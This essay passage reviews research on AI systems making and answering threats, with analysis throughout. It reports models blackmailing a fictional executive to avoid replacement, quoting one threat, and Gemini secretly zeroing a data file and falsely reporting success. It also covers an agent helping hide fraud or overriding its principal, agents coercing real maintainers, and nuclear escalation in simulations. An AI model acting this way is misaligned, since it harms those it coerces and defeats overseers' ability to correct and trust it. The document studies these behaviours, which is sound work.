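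It is harder to establish how often states carry out a threat after a refusal. Sechser recorded whether the threatening state used force, but doesn't report how often it did so after the target refused. In 1990, Iraq refused to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies drove it out. In 1979, Iran refused to release its American hostages, and the American threat of force had faded by the time Iran let them go in 1981. Even a complete count would mix threats that failed with wars the stronger side wanted anyway. Austria, for example, made demands of Serbia in 1914 that it hoped Serbia would reject.

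AI agents may doubt each other's resolve as states do, and an AI that looks weak may invite more threats. But a state has to mobilise an army to show resolve, whereas an AI might only have to reveal its code. If this makes threats more credible, fewer targets may refuse, but those that do are more likely to see the threat carried out. Governments have also misjudged each other many times without destroying everything they cared about. If a single threat could involve billions of minds, an AI couldn't safely learn from experience how often refusal works.

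## How current AI systems make and answer threats

Researchers have used simulations to test how language models handle threats, which is safer than learning from experience. Most of these tests have the model make threats rather than receive them. In the best-known experiments, a model blackmails a fictional executive or leads a state through a nuclear crisis.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

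*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email and let them send messages without approval. Each model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. In one run, Claude told him, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

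The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Twelve of the 16 models tested did so in more than half their runs. GPT-4o did so in only 15% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in none, though a small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%. Developers have since released newer models, which these rates don't cover.

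The prospect of being replaced was enough to make some models misbehave, and so was a conflict over goals, in which the researchers told the model to promote American interests and the company then stopped pursuing those interests. No model misbehaved when neither condition was present.

The set-up also made the alternatives to a threat look hopeless. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic designed it this way to steer any misbehaviour into one form that was easy to count. It observed that models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had them. The 96% is therefore the rate at which Claude Opus 4 made a threat when a threat looked like the only thing that could work, a position an ordinary email assistant would rarely be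 in.

When the researchers asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real. So the models don't seem to have just been playing along with an obvious test.

Kyle is in Bob's position, and the model would give up far less by carrying out its threat than Alice would by pressing her button, since sending an email takes almost no effort. But the model can't send anything once Kyle has wiped it, so it would have to expose him beforehand or schedule the emails. If he has made up his mind, exposing him gains the model nothing. He may still give in, because he has so much to lose that even a small chance of exposure could be enough.

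The blackmail rates measure how often models make threats, but they don't show what a model would do after a refusal. A follow-up experiment could test this by having Kyle reply, a few minutes before the wipe, that nothing will change his mind. If the model exposed him anyway, it would be acting either out of something like spite or on a policy of carrying out its threats.

In one recorded run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options: accept the shutdown, threaten Kyle, tell his wife, tell the whole staff, or ask him to talk. Telling his wife or the staff would have hurt Kyle without demanding anything from him. The model chose the threat, and worded it vaguely so that it could deny having made one. This looks more like extortion than spite, but a single run is weak evidence.

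### Why newer Claude models stopped

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains what Anthropic thinks went wrong and what fixed it.

They considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, another part of the training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. When it was given an email account to run, it relied on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. It treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it. In a related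 test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The explanation that Claude was acting out a familiar plot is compatible with its worse behaviour in runs it judged to be real, since a character in a story would also say that its situation was real. As The Next Web points out, Kyle would receive the same email either way. But the explanation matters for predicting what an AI will do after making a threat, because an AI acting out a plot may carry out the threat to follow the plot, even when it has nothing to gain.

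Showing the model good behaviour only partly fixed the problem. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like the one in the blackmail scenario. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

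A tendency to blackmail is not an inevitable result of capability, and developers can train much of it away. But the improvement may not extend to situations unlike the training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios.

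The zero scores may also make the newest models look safer than they are. Kutasov and colleagues chose models for their experiments whose original training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so that training couldn't have included accounts of it. Later models may have been trained on such accounts and may recognise the test. The scores cover only Claude, and an extortionist who wants an agent that makes threats can choose another model or retrain one.

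### Sabotage and exposure instead of threats

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They describe four: secretly sabotaging work, helping with fraud, mislabelling transcripts, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. Blackmail is not among them, but they were looking for striking failures and could have missed it.

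In the sabotage scenario, an AI works on a fictional project to remove certain internal features from a model. The AI has objected that this would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project leader overrules it and limits where it can post. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered cancelling the job but reasoned that the team would just restart it. It replaced a data file with zeros, so that the training appeared to work but changed nothing, and reported success. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 runs. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. All 11 sometimes blocked or changed the work openly without permission.

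Gemini got what a blackmailer would have asked for, and nobody had to give in. A threat would have warned the project leader and left the decision with her. An agent with enough access to get its way quietly has little use for threats, just as an AI strong enough to seize Bob's resources has little reason to extort him. A fall in the blackmail rate therefore doesn't have to mean that models resist less. (Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so its behaviour in real work could differ.)

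The fraud scenario is closer to the blackmail test, because the AI finds records that could ruin the person it works for. He is a company founder who has moved $35,000 to his own account and wants help misleading his investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him hide the transfer. In another, it told a lawyer what it had found and later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Neither account includes an offer to keep quiet in exchange for something. But GPT-5.5 was not facing replacement, so it had less to bargain for than the models that blackmailed Kyle.

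### Nuclear crises between AI leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which AI agents could threaten each other. In each run, the same model controlled all eight nations for 14 simulated days. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate, even when nothing had provoked them.

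GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the scenario without a provocation, or about one per simulation. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose them about 7% of the time, or roughly 20 times per simulation. In one run, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a rival that had just acquired nuclear weapons. This was closer to preventive war than to carrying out a threat, and the study did not measure how often threats worked.

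*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI models make and answer threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders stated what they intended to do and could add a conditional threat. They then chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each leader saw the other's statement and action only after both had chosen.

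The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%), and stayed at the same level or escalated after the rest. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic about threats meant as deterrence. If Claude warns that it will retaliate against a nuclear launch and its opponent keeps fighting a conventional war, the warning may have worked, but Payne's measure would still record a failure. The measure may also overstate how well threats work, because some opponents would have de-escalated anyway. To find out what the threats achieved, we would have to compare the 27% with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

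The overall figure also describes mainly one model, since GPT-5.2 made 85% of the threats:

| Model | Conditional threats | Acted about as announced | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 241 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The last three columns compare each turn's announcement with the action that followed. They don't directly measure how often a model carried out a conditional threat, but they show that the models bluffed in different ways. Claude usually did as it said while the stakes were low. Once the crisis turned nuclear, its actions went beyond its announcements 60% to 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 was more likely to do less than it had announced. In one game, after Claude had used a nuclear weapon, GPT-5.2 promised "appropriate measures"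 against any nuclear attack, and Claude wrote in its private notes that GPT-5.2's pretensions were hollow.

At least one side used tactical or more powerful nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The other side rarely backed down in response. It did so after four of 28 such turns by one of Payne's counts, and 18% of the time by another. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and a simulated accident built into the rules escalated it to all-out war.

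### A reputation that stopped being reliable

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight games that had a deadline, and won six of them. It used them in only one of the six games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models. When it was behind and about to run out of turns, it reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was certain defeat.

GPT-5.2's opponents did not expect it to escalate as a deadline approached. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings were a bluff, because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it said. GPT-5.2 then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into a full-scale attack. Gemini's inference was reasonable given its opponent's record, but that record came from turns on which GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

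The same could happen to someone who tests a copy of Alice before deciding whether to pay her. If the copy backs down a thousand times when it can always try again later, that is poor evidence of what Alice will do on her last chance. The tests would have to include deadlines and anything else about the real situation that might change her behaviour.

Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. Two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pair played only one game, so we can't separate the effect of credibility from that of the model. Whether credibility speeds up a conflict probably depends on what each side believes the other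 will do. GPT-5.2 was very believable when it signalled restraint, and other models took advantage of that.

### Whether models give in

The models in Payne's games could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, but none ever did. The most accommodating action they took was to send all forces back to where they had started, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. When they de-escalated, they usually only fought less hard.

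Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn escalation than capitulation, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game may be a simpler explanation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, leaders were told that they would lose their allies if they backed down, and in another that whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

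Payne replies that the same instructions produced very different behaviour in different models, so the instructions can't have determined everything. This is a good answer to the claim that the models were just re-enacting the Cold War, but it doesn't apply to the lack of concessions, because all three models behaved the same way there.

These incentives also make the games a poor model of extortion. Alice loses $500 by pressing her button, whereas a leader who carried out a threat to escalate usually gained ground. Bob can avoid his loss by paying a tenth of it, but a leader who conceded fell behind and might face another demand on the next turn. A model that would readily pay Alice might therefore refuse to concede in such a game.

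Refusal didn't stop the threats either. GPT-5.2 kept making them even though most failed, because it lost only some credibility when it didn't follow through.

The games also provide little evidence about spite or decision theory. One side's gain in territory was the other's loss, so a model that wanted to win and a model that wanted its rival to suffer would often choose the same move. A model might refuse a threat because it follows a policy of never rewarding threats, or only because conceding would lose it territory. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need a case in which giving in clearly does less harm to the model's goals than refusing, and the threatener can predict the model's answer. The surrogate-goal experiment included threats that could be escaped with a small loss, but the researchers had to instruct the models when to give in.

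### Developers' rules

A developer could specify in writing how a model should respond to threats. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude and OpenAI has the Model Spec, while Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, according to Lynch and colleagues. Under the constitution, Claude should not deceive or manipulate the people it works for or sabotage their tasks, and it should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Blackmailing Kyle would clearly violate the constitution.

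These passages are about threats Claude might make. When Claude is the target of a threat, being honest with its users doesn't determine whether it should pay. If a hacker threatens to leak a user's files, Claude could be completely open with the user and still have to choose between paying and refusing.

A published rule that a model will refuse to give in to threats would work as a commitment only if threateners expected the model to follow it under pressure. The results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training the model on a few thousand examples of an AI refusing to pay might not be enough to make it do so. The developer would probably also have to teach the model why refusing can be worthwhile despite the harm it risks, and then test the model in situations unlike the training examples.

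### Threats without commitments

None of these experiments gave a model a way to bind itself to carrying out a threat. Payne's leaders could announce one thing and do another. They couldn't read each other's code or hand a decision to a machine that would carry it out whatever happened. Kyle had only an email by which to judge the threat. The models could build a reputation, but they had no equivalent of Alice's deposit or her rewritten goals.

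A model that refuses a doubtful threat might give in if it could read the program that would carry it out. Payne cites survey experiments on people in which nuclear threats could gain credibility when backed by an automated system, because humans had less control. If models respond the same way, threats that come with proof would succeed more than 27% of the time. Such threats could also set off a commitment race.

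Researchers could test whether models race to commit first by making a small change to Payne's game. Each leader could hand its launch decision to a short program that the other leader could read one turn later. If models hurried to submit uncompromising programs before seeing their rival's, that would be direct evidence of a race. If they waited, or added conditions that let both sides back down, that would support the view that capable agents can avoid such a race.

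### Two incidents outside simulations

When Anthropic published its blackmail study, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. By the summer of 2026, at least one clear case of attempted coercion had occurred. According to Lynch and colleagues, an autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, and the volunteer who maintained the library rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision.

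The agent inflicted the harm first, so the attack wasn't strictly a threat. It could still work like one if the target expected more attacks, much as Alice shows she is serious by pressing the first of ten small buttons. Writing the attack also took the agent almost no effort, which makes such pressure hard to deter.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more serious incident in August 2026. In 10 of 122 attempts at its cybersecurity challenges, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its safeguards against cyber misuse, took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Scientific American, it looked up the project's maintainers and used invented online identities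 to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused.

AISI describes this as social engineering and doesn't mention the agent threatening any harm if the maintainer refused. The invented identities still matter for extortion because one agent can use them to look like several independent people, and can drop them as soon as they get a bad reputation. This is a practical reason to give agents unique identifiers.

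AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. It may have treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. If so, a model could coerce a real person while reasoning as if the situation were simulated, and its developer couldn't rely on it to notice that the person was real.
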